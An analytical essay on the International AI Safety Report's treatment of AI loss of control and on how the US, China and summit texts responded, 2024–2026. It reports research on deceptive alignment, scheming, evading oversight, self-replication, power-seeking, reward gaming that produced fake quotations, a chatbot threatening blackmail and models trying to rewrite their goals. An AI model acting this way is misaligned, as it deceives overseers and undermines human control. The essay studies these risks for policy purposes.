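Governments had the interim report when they met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, had listed "autonomous systems exceeding human control" among the concerns about AI in one of the report's forewords. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces the three texts that the summit produced.

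| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Names the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |

The Statement of Intent has the stronger language. Its signatories, including the Biden administration, intended to use assessments such as the Safety Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Although "where appropriate" lets each government decide when to do so, the statement comes close to a promise to treat the Safety Report as a shared baseline. But it was an agreement between the United States and its partners. The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington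 think tank CSIS, so China had no chance to refuse.

In the Ministerial Statement, governments only "note" the publication of the interim edition, but they resolve to work together on future reports. They are far more specific about loss of control than they were at Bletchley Park. They recognise that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for example by circumventing safeguards, through manipulation and deception, or by copying itself and adapting without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" covers what a model tends to do, in addition to what it is able to do. They also acknowledge the need to prevent misalignment.

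The ministers' passage is at least as likely to share a source with the interim report as to come from the report itself. Bengio's team had just named persuasion and autonomous replication among the capabilities that could make loss of control more likely, but the team took these ideas from earlier research, which officials could have read for themselves. The ministers did not cite the report for this passage, and the negotiators had only five days with the published version.

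China took part this time but did not adopt the statement. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists nineteen governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions, and China is the only one it does not also list as adopting the statement. Of the thirty countries with a nominee on the panel, Brazil and Ireland did not adopt it either, but the ministry does not list them as main participants, and the EU's signature partly covered Ireland.

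The Japanese record gives no reason. China had told the Americans a week earlier that it wanted the UN to lead, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which was not a UN text either. The ministers also gave a large role to cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and China had no such institute. The United States supported the wording on systems that evade human oversight, but China did not.

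### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the United States and China had never made this statement before. China's official summary made the same point, as Dawn reported in *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for 'smooth transition'*.

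Nothing indicates that the Safety Report contributed to this. The White House presented the leaders' agreement on AI as building on the two governments' dialogue and their support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN. The interim report also excluded military AI, so anyone preparing for the Lima meeting would have found very little in it about nuclear command.

The statement also addresses a different problem from the one that most divided the experts. It concerns a decision that leaders could choose to delegate to a machine, which is closer to passive than to active loss of control. A president can promise to keep that decision for himself while thinking it absurd that an AI system might resist shutdown. Still, Beijing and Washington had found one sentence about human control that both could state officially. They did so in direct talks, without a scientific report, two months before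 Biden left office.

### The Carnegie critique

Pouget and colleagues critiqued the Safety Report in detail in a paper that grew out of a workshop the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but criticised it mostly for its design.

Pouget and colleagues thought the report's scope was narrow. It covered only general-purpose AI, which left out tools that already affected millions of people, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. It also kept to risks and neglected other matters that many governments cared about just as much. Pouget and colleagues cited the Irish dissent on this point. They also saw why the problem was difficult to fix. A narrow report could frustrate countries that were more afraid of missing out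 on AI than of the technology itself, and they named China and France among these. A broad report would take longer and might lead Britain and the United States to fear that other topics were crowding out the dangers, so the choice of scope could itself divide the rivals.

They also objected that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. The chair had full control of the text, and the writers had no way to use classified or proprietary data or to consider the public's views. The initial mandate ran for only one year and was nearly over.

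Bengio had conceded some of this in advance. In his closing note to the interim edition, he attributed many of the gaps to a lack of time, invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full edition, and promised more coverage of the unequal distribution of AI between countries. Britain had also been accused of setting the procedures alone, but the UK government (2025) later stated that the chair and the panel had agreed them. Both accounts could be true if Britain drafted the rules and the nominees accepted them.

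Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single report could be fast, independent and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two.

- The UN would run a process in which member states help to shape the findings, much as in the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks and could take several years per cycle.
- Independent scientists would write a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, much like Bengio's, but with a permanent home and wider participation.

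The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own, and the two could share advisers. Neither should have to wait for the other. They offered the Stern Review as a precedent. The British government commissioned this 2006 study of the economics of climate change, and it influenced UN work without any formal link.

Finding a permanent host for the report was the weak point of the plan. The network of AI safety institutes had the right expertise, but its members were ten friendly countries and the EU, and nobody knew whether it would welcome a Chinese institute. The OECD was good at yearly technical reports but unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body linking scientific organisations, posed fewer diplomatic problems but depended largely on funding for individual projects. Because the report was meant to serve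 both Beijing and Washington, excluding China would be a more serious defect than relying on project funding.

Two reports might also give rivals two baselines. A government that disliked the yearly findings could say it was waiting for the UN's, and China already preferred the UN. Pouget and colleagues also warned that some states might feel excluded and reject the UN's conclusions if these relied too heavily on the independent report. They still recommended two reports, but said a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable choice if only one process were possible.

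According to the United Nations, its advisory body on AI proposed a scientific panel in its final report that year. Pouget and colleagues had advised Britain to keep its process going until something else could take over, and in January 2025 the UK government announced that it would do so. It had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home, and Bengio would remain chair for 2025.

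## The first full report on loss of control, January 2025

The UK government published the first full edition on 29 January 2025. Its 96 contributing experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. More than a dozen companies reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the list of reviewers, although its tests supplied much of the newest evidence on loss of control.

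Loss of control still came under malfunctions, but the discussion of it grew from about three pages to ten.

### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation that leaves people "with no clear path to regaining control" of one or more AI systems. Control means the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or stop it when it behaves in unwanted ways.

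Unlike the interim edition's definition, this one does not mention harm, so a system could be out of control without causing any. The report discusses the consequences separately. It says that some experts take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously, but that researchers have described only in general terms how loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

Passive loss of control can begin when AI systems make decisions that are too fast, complex or opaque for people to check, or when people trust the systems and no rule requires them to check. The International AI Safety Report cites research on automation bias, which contains many cases of people complacently following a computer's recommendation. It also notes that a company or government may delegate more than it would like to keep up with a competitor.

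In active loss of control, a system may hide what it is doing or make itself difficult to shut down, either because somebody designed or instructed it to or without anyone intending it. Researchers had paid most attention to the unintended cases, and the International AI Safety Report also focuses on them. It gives passive loss of control one paragraph and notes near the end that the subject has received "particularly limited study".

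The International AI Safety Report said least about the part of loss of control that Washington and Beijing had already discussed, which left a gap in a text meant for rival governments. Two months earlier, Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons had concerned something close to passive loss of control. The report again left out military AI, and there was little research on passive loss of control to review.

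### Ten capabilities and a verdict

Active loss of control would require a system that can undermine human control and does so. Researchers, many of them at leading AI companies, had proposed ten capabilities, some combination of which might be enough to undermine human control.

| Capability | What the system could do |
|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Plan and carry out long tasks with many tools, and delegate parts of them |
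| Deception | Systematically cause people to believe false things |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach a goal by evading oversight |
| Theory of mind | Work out what people believe, want and are thinking |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, its surroundings and how people can modify it |
| Persuasion | Convince people to do or believe something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself and adjust how it spreads |
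| AI development | Modify itself or build stronger AI systems |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons |
| General research and development | Do research and create technology in many fields |

A system would not necessarily need all ten. Nobody knew which combination would be enough, and the answer depends partly on the safeguards around a system and on what people connect it to, such as critical infrastructure. Better oversight would raise the level of capability needed, and some kinds of AI progress could help improve oversight.

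Much of the new evidence concerned o1, then OpenAI's newest system. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested it for all ten capabilities or commissioned others to do so. One outside organisation found that o1 had made strong advances in theory of mind and had the basic capabilities for simple scheming. The International AI Safety Report called such capabilities rudimentary and the overall progress since May 2024 "modest".

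That word is debatable for programming, which they counted among the relevant skills. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, the best score had risen from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by the interim edition and 42% by the full report. Still, fixing bugs is a long way from evading the people who run the system. The field also lacked widely accepted tests for many of the ten capabilities, and researchers disagreed about how to interpret the existing tests.

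The January 2025 International AI Safety Report states without hedging that existing systems "are not capable of undermining human control" and that experts agree they pose no meaningful risk of active loss of control. The executive summary is slightly softer and refers to a "broad consensus".

The International AI Safety Report left open whether AI would develop the capabilities needed to escape control within the next several years, because it found the evidence compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. If progress was extremely rapid, this could not be ruled out. If it was slower, this was unlikely. People who disagreed about how soon AI systems could escape control were therefore largely disagreeing about how fast AI would improve.

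### Why a system might resist control

Some people might want AI to take over. The International AI Safety Report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. The report warns that, without adequate safeguards, one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be able to instruct it to resist interference and ignore later requests. The report found little research on preventing this and limited evidence about how many people would try.

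Most of the concern is about AI systems that might resist human control without being told to. To do so, a system would have to be misaligned, and the report states that existing systems often are, to some degree. It gives the example of an early chatbot that told a philosophy professor it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose its user. Its developers had not intended this.

One cause of misalignment is goal misspecification, a mismatch between what a developer rewards and what the developer wants. It had already led chatbots to flatter their users. In one study, people had limited time to judge an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but more often false, with fake quotations that the judges believed were real.

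Another cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system receives correct feedback but learns the wrong goal from it. The agent that went to the coin's old location is an example. The report found little evidence that this was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI at the time, and generalisation usually improves when a system learns from more varied examples.

A more capable system could misgeneralise in a new way, though. The report compares it to a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off only when the owner is home. An AI system that can tell when people are watching could likewise learn to behave well only then, which the report calls deceptive alignment. The report cites evidence that standard safety techniques cannot easily detect and fix some cases of it. But researchers had mostly studied it in artificial settings, so the evidence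 showed little about how likely it was to arise in practice.

The report also returns to the mathematical argument that capable systems would tend to seek power. Even a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. But some of the key mathematical models treat every lesson a system could draw from its training as equally likely. If 90 of 100 possible lessons would lead a system to resist control, this assumption gives a 90% chance of resistance, even though real training might nearly always produce one of the other ten. It was also unclear whether existing AI models had "goals" in the sense the mathematics requires.

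### How a disputed claim reached the summary

Researchers disagreed about whether goal misspecification would become easier or harder to fix as AI systems improved. The International AI Safety Report concluded that the "evidence is mixed", and its references show the basis for this conclusion.

The report gives two reasons why the problem might get harder. People will probably find it harder to judge an AI system's work as the tasks become more complex. There is also some evidence that, at least in some contexts, more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback process by finding unwanted behaviour that it mistakenly rewards.

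Human feedback had substantially reduced some forms of misalignment, such as offensive outputs. Researchers were also developing ways for AI to help people give feedback, and some experiments suggested that this help already made people faster or more accurate.

The report cites two papers both for the difficulty of judging complex work and for the idea that AI could help with it. They are *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, and *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. A paper that proposes a remedy usually has to describe the problem, so a worried reader and a confident one could both cite this research without misreading it.

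"Mixed" is a fair description, but the two bodies of evidence partly concern different things. People can usually recognise offensive outputs, so the decline in these outputs shows that feedback works on faults people can see. The judges missed the fake quotations. Hidden faults like these matter more for loss of control, so the experiments in which AI helped people give feedback are the more relevant reassurance. The International AI Safety Report does not weigh the evidence this way.

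The report reaches the same conclusion about goal misgeneralisation. Earlier in the discussion, it uses the mixed evidence to explain why experts disagree about the likelihood of active loss of control in the next several years. The executive summary omits the studies and keeps only the interim edition's three groups of experts. The group that had considered loss of control unlikely but severe now sees a "modest-likelihood risk", and the report does not explain the change. The key findings are shorter still. They place loss of control in a group of risks that some experts think are decades away and others expect to cause large-scale harm within a few years.

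At this point, the claim is about experts rather than AI systems. A nominee who thought loss of control was fantasy could accept it, because other experts did think otherwise, and so could a nominee who was alarmed. The published text does not show who asked for which qualification. Because the nominees only advised Bengio, they also had less reason than IPCC delegates to fight over each word. Under the disclaimer, the text does not represent even Bengio's views.

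### What the disagreement rested on

The writers thought the dispute probably arose partly because the available evidence was hard to interpret and extrapolate from. That is plausible, but some experts may also have rejected the risk without knowing one of the main arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that most participants were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the standard term for the argument that most goals give a system a reason to seek power. Even so, 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

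The International AI Safety Report made several other claims with little or no qualification. Developers understood little about how their models worked internally. No existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and computer scientists could not guarantee that a given system would never do a given thing. The report stated just as firmly that predictions of greater capability alone do not justify concern about loss of control, because there must also be some reason to expect a system to use its capabilities in ways that would lead to it.

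These claims are a better shared baseline than the estimates of likelihood, because a Chinese and an American official could both accept that nobody can guarantee how their own country's best AI system will behave, whatever they think about the chance of catastrophe.

### The evidence dilemma

Because AI advances quickly, governments often have to make decisions before they have much evidence. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave governments unprepared when the danger arrives. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". To show how fast a risk can appear, it gives the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

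Preparing for loss of control could take a long time. Suppose the necessary research and institutions take five years to develop, and clear evidence appears two years before the danger. A government that waits for the evidence will be three years late, but one that starts immediately may spend a great deal on a danger that never materialises. The International AI Safety Report mentions both risks and does not choose between them.

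Deceptive alignment makes waiting for evidence less useful than it would be for most risks. A government that waited to act on student cheating could see how many students were doing it. But a deceptively aligned system would behave well in tests, so a government could collect years of misleading results and become more confident because of them. The International AI Safety Report warns that waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time to act if such systems were common and progress was extremely rapid.

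The International AI Safety Report describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. Both approaches need good tests, and according to the report, the tests of the time often missed hazards and gave inaccurate estimates of what a system could do.

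The dilemma is harder for rivals, because a country that delays alone still faces much of the risk. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that governments may do less about risks when they see a trade-off with international competition. It adds that mechanisms in computing hardware might one day help countries verify an agreement, but reliable ones did not yet exist. China and the United States could therefore have agreed entirely on the dilemma and still had good reason not to act first.

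### Why the writers recommend no policies

The writers aimed to be useful for policy without being "in any way prescriptive". They thought policymakers should weigh opportunities against risks and decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves. They had also left most of AI's benefits out of the report, so it did not cover everything needed to recommend a law. Avoiding recommendations probably also helped keep thirty governments involved, since a nominee can accept a description of a danger more easily than a demand for regulation.

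Some readers missed the distinction. For example, a picture caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) says the report "pushed for tighter regulations".

### The note on o3

After the deadline for evidence but before the UK government published the report, OpenAI announced the first test results of a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about it. The model had done significantly better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and had outperformed many human experts on some of them. Bengio admitted that he was among the experts who until recently had thought the abstract reasoning result was out of reach.

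The improvement came partly from letting the model use more computing power while it worked on a problem. The extra computing is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which showed that costs were falling. Bengio also thought the results made it more important to understand how developers' use of AI might speed up AI development.

He listed loss of control among the risks that the new results could affect, and asked people to keep in mind when reading the report's risk assessments that AI had since become more capable. But he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks, because there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world. The conclusion that existing systems could not undermine human control stayed in the report.

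The International AI Safety Report had made the near-term risk depend on the speed of progress, and Bengio's short note described the o3 results as evidence that the pace might stay high or even accelerate. This supported the experts who expected extremely rapid progress, but the writers had no time to reconsider what it meant for the near-term risk.

Only eight weeks passed between the last evidence and publication, but an important result appeared in that time. A faster schedule would have left less time for review. Bengio's team later added the shorter updates because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual Report", according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

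### Too much speculation?

Many sceptics thought the debate about AI gave too much attention to speculative dangers. According to Brookings, policymakers tend to dismiss concerns about existential risk as "overblown and speculative". Some of the sceptics had helped to produce the report, including Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* names their book *AI Snake Oil* as a favourite case against existential risk.

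*Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) quotes Kapoor's complaint that discussion had shifted from evidence-based safety to "arguments based on speculation and existential risks". He was talking about the wider debate and praised the report as an evidence-based overview, but a critic could make a similar case against the report. Loss of control, which had not happened, received ten pages, more than any other risk except those to the environment. Bias received eight pages and reliability four, although biased and unreliable systems had already caused harm.

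The full report was also less careful than the interim edition in one place. The interim edition had noted that the well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI does not explicitly mention loss of control. The full report dropped this caveat and said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign the statement.

The best argument for giving loss of control so much space is that a contested risk takes more pages to explain than a familiar one. Much of the discussion covers weaknesses in the case for concern, and a reader would not conclude from it that the systems of 2024 were about to escape. The length seems reasonable given how severe the worst outcomes would be.

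### Too little alarm?

A worried reader could complain that the report waited for proof of a danger that might become obvious only when it was too late to prevent. The report called the new capabilities "modest" and "rudimentary" shortly before o3 appeared. It also put one of the more troubling findings, that general-purpose AI systems had tried to rewrite their own goals in experiments, in a separate chapter on technical challenges, where a reader who turned straight to the section on loss of control would miss it.

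Later events partly supported this complaint. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published with the second edition, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By then, some leading models had shown early signs of deception and awareness of their situation.

But the same remark is also a defense of the first edition. If the evidence appeared during 2025, the report could not have included it in January. The report could have given more warning of how quickly the evidence might appear, although Bengio's note gave some. Moving the experiments on goals into the discussion of loss of control would have been an easy improvement.

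### Too technical?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, had a different objection. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, users and organisations, and that studying the AI model alone cannot establish it. He also complained that the report did not explain how its list of risks was chosen or whether it was complete.

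Dobbe's argument applies well to loss of control. Whether people can stop a system depends on who has the authority to do so, whether they are paying attention and what would be lost by switching it off. These questions are central to passive loss of control, which the report hardly discussed. The report did recognise that the capabilities needed to undermine control depend on human oversight, and it did not recommend a purely technical cure. Dobbe welcomed its reference to system safety, an engineering approach that treats people and organisations as part of the system, but regretted that the executive summary left it out.

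### Something for everyone?

The most serious criticism of a report meant to serve rival states is that its balanced wording lets each government read what it prefers. This criticism also applied to the interim edition. The ministers who introduced the full edition emphasised different things. In the UK government's press release, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, described AI as a way to kickstart economic growth and said that safety must be "baked in from the outset". Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, presented safety as a foundation for trust and adoption. Neither mentioned loss of control. Britain and France were allies and close partners in this project, so the Chinese and American governments could easily have differed much more in the lessons they drew.

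Bengio told reporters that the experts disagreed about both timing and scenarios, and that "nobody has a crystal ball", Newsday reported. Kapoor thought this openness about the disagreement was useful, because the points on which experts disagree often need more research.

Another reply, from *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on the role of a leading AI conference, is that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. The paper's example comes from the Safety Report, which records high-level agreement on judging openly released models by their "marginal" risk, meaning how much they add to the danger that already exists from other technologies. Experts could accept this standard and still disagree about how large the marginal risk was.

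For loss of control, the report had no such standard. The closest it came was a list of missing evidence, which included better tests of capabilities, studies of misalignment in existing systems and analysis of which capabilities a system would need to escape control. It emphasized the need for evidence from independent evaluators, because companies have an economic interest in how their systems appear. China and the United States could have agreed to collect some of this evidence without first agreeing on how large the risk was, but the report did not commit them to do so.

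## What governments did with the first report during 2025

Governments had a chance to use the full report less than two weeks after its release, when Bengio presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and India chaired the summit. According to Business Standard, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the closing statement. China signed it, but the United States refused, as did Britain, which had commissioned the report.

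The signatories did not name the Safety Report, though many of them had helped to produce it. They praised the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but most of the statement concerned access to AI, jobs, energy and development. They also reaffirmed a plan to create a scientific panel at the United Nations that would produce its own assessment.

The Paris statement also doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control. Australia's Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the text as building on the two earlier summits, but on this subject it said less than ministers had in Seoul, where they described models that copy themselves and evade oversight. China's signature in Paris is therefore no evidence of its view on loss of control, and the summit did not pass even the easiest of the four tests, a joint text that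 names the report.

Britain and the United States did not sign the summit statement, for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued to study loss of control.

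### What Vance said in Paris

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and promised an American plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary" regime. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

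Vance did not dispute any finding in the Safety Report. Most of his complaints were about European rules on online content and data protection, which have little to do with loss of control, and Bengio's team had not recommended any regulation. But he told the governments present that caution was the bigger danger. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported evidence of a widening three-way rift over the technology. After this speech, an American official would have taken a political risk by citing the report.

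### Citing, borrowing and relying

A government cites the Safety Report when it names the report in an official text. It borrows the report's categories when it sorts risks the same way in its own rules, and it relies on a finding when that finding is part of its reason for a decision.

During 2025, California came closest to relying on the Safety Report, through the state's expert advisers. Singapore published a research agenda that explicitly builds on the report. In their main policy documents, the Trump administration and the Chinese government both took positions on controlling AI without citing the report.

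### Washington narrows the question

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre would still test advanced models, but Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

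Giving priority to "demonstrable" risks amounts to an answer to the evidence dilemma, because an agency that does so will tend to leave dangers that do not show up in tests until last. But the January report had found that existing systems could not undermine human control, so an official who read it carefully could have defended Lutnick's list for 2025.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. The plan includes a short passage on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

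This is very close to one of the firmest claims in the Safety Report, that developers understand little about how their models work. The White House did not cite the report and did not need to, since AI companies had been saying the same thing for years. It also gave a different reason for concern, that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It did not say whether "control" covered a system that tries to evade its operators.

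Vance came closer to the subject in May, when Ross Douthat interviewed him for *The New York Times*. He said he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had co-written a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not do the same.

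That answer is more interesting than the Paris speech because Vance treated the danger as a real possibility but could not predict what Beijing would do. A shared baseline is supposed to help with this, at least a little, by letting each side know what the other has been told. But Vance had learned about the risk from a scenario by private forecasters, and he had no reason to think that Chinese leaders had read it.

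In September, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* quotes the remark. His objection did not strictly apply to the Safety Report, which had no power to control anything, but it still made an international report on AI risk awkward for his colleagues to support. A few months later, the administration decided not to back the second edition.

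### Beijing writes about losing control

Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior members of the Communist Party, warned about an AI race a few days before the first full edition came out, so he cannot have been responding to the finished report. At Davos in January 2025, he said that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a danger that is likely but neglected. He compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

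In February, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. China had no such body at the time of the Seoul summit.

Three days after the American plan, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* lists the proposals on safety, which include risk assessments, emergency response, a system for sharing information about threats, testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise, and more money for interpretability research. Both governments had therefore called for work on interpretability in the same week, but there is no sign that either took the idea from the Safety Report or from the other.

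China's most detailed statement came on 15 September, in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260, the country's main standards committee for cybersecurity, released it with the national computer emergency centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework says that future AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humanity for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the passage. No American policy document of 2025 was nearly as explicit about these risks.

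The drafters also proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that operators have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). They wanted developers to test their models regularly for signs that control could fail. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official commentary on the framework, counted its treatment of extreme risks among the most important changes from the first version.

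It is harder to say how seriously the government takes this. Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN a week later. That makes it better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a diplomatic text would be. However, the framework is not binding, loss of control is only one of nearly thirty risks in it, and political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety and security, so a document about AI *anquan* may cover both censorship and catastrophic risks.

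A week after the framework, TC260 published more practical guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. Companies have to report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines, which would have been the natural place to plan for it if officials had thought it was at all near. A year later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found Chinese regulators still focused primarily on information security and content, and judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support from them.

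Chinese officials did discuss human control of AI abroad. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke at the same Security Council session as Kratsios and said that AI must stay under human control at all times. His examples were autonomous weapons and terrorism, though, and keeping weapons under human command doesn't require a view on whether an AI system might resist shutdown. The next day he announced China's support for the new UN scientific panel.

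An interview with Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, also shows where Chinese analysts looked for authority. According to Concordia AI's summary, she named two global dangers, loss of control over self-learning systems and misjudgement between great powers. On loss of control, she cited António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had compared the risk to pandemics.

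### Do the report's categories appear in Chinese law?

Participants in a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk "appear in Chinese AI law" and drive later work on tracking risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers or citing a Chinese text. If the participants were right, this would be the best evidence that Beijing uses the Safety Report.

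China has no standalone law on AI. In October 2025 it revised its Cybersecurity Law, adding an article in which the state promises to support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI found that the article creates no new obligations for developers and does not directly address specific risks. Chinese legal scholars have drafted model AI laws, which have no legal force, and the participants may have had these in mind when they referred to a "law".

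They may also have meant the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is not a law but sorts risks into three categories. Inherent risks arise from the technology, application risks from how people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. These look similar to the report's categories of malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, and several of the same dangers fall under matching categories.

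| Danger | Safety Report, January 2025 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Malfunctions | Inherent |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Malicious use | Application |
| Loss of jobs | Systemic | Derivative |
| Demand for electricity | Systemic | Derivative |
| Leaks of personal data | Systemic | Inherent |
| AI escaping human control | Malfunctions | Derivative |

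The last row is the strongest evidence against direct borrowing. The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a malfunction because it would start with a system that does not do what people intended. TC260 lists it among the effects on society, next to unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots. The report also traces active loss of control to misalignment combined with certain capabilities, none of which requires a system to be conscious, whereas TC260 mentions an awakening of self-awareness.

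The dates also weaken the case that the Safety Report influenced the framework. TC260 published the framework's first version in September 2024, more than four months before the first full edition of the report. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that this version already warned of AI becoming self-aware and escaping control. TC260 could have drawn on the interim edition, which came out in May 2024 and which China's nominee had commented on, but nobody has documented that it did.

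The derivative category is the one most likely to have been borrowed from the Safety Report, because it resembles "systemic" risk and seems to have been added later. Geopolitechs counts three categories in the first version of the framework. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, counts only two, inherent and application, and Jiang also describes the third as new. If SESEC and Jiang are right, TC260 added the derivative category eight months after the Safety Report appeared. But Chinese engineers already had the term, since Fang Binxing, a prominent cybersecurity specialist, had distinguished inherent from derivative security problems in a 2020 book on AI security.

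The official English text of the first version of TC260's framework, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), presents it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched before the Bletchley Park summit. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the same origin for the second version, and presents the third as a response to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it. Governments have reasons to credit their own initiatives, so these accounts don't prove where the framework came from, but they do mean that Beijing was not using the Safety Report's name to persuade anyone. The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the same three-part structure.

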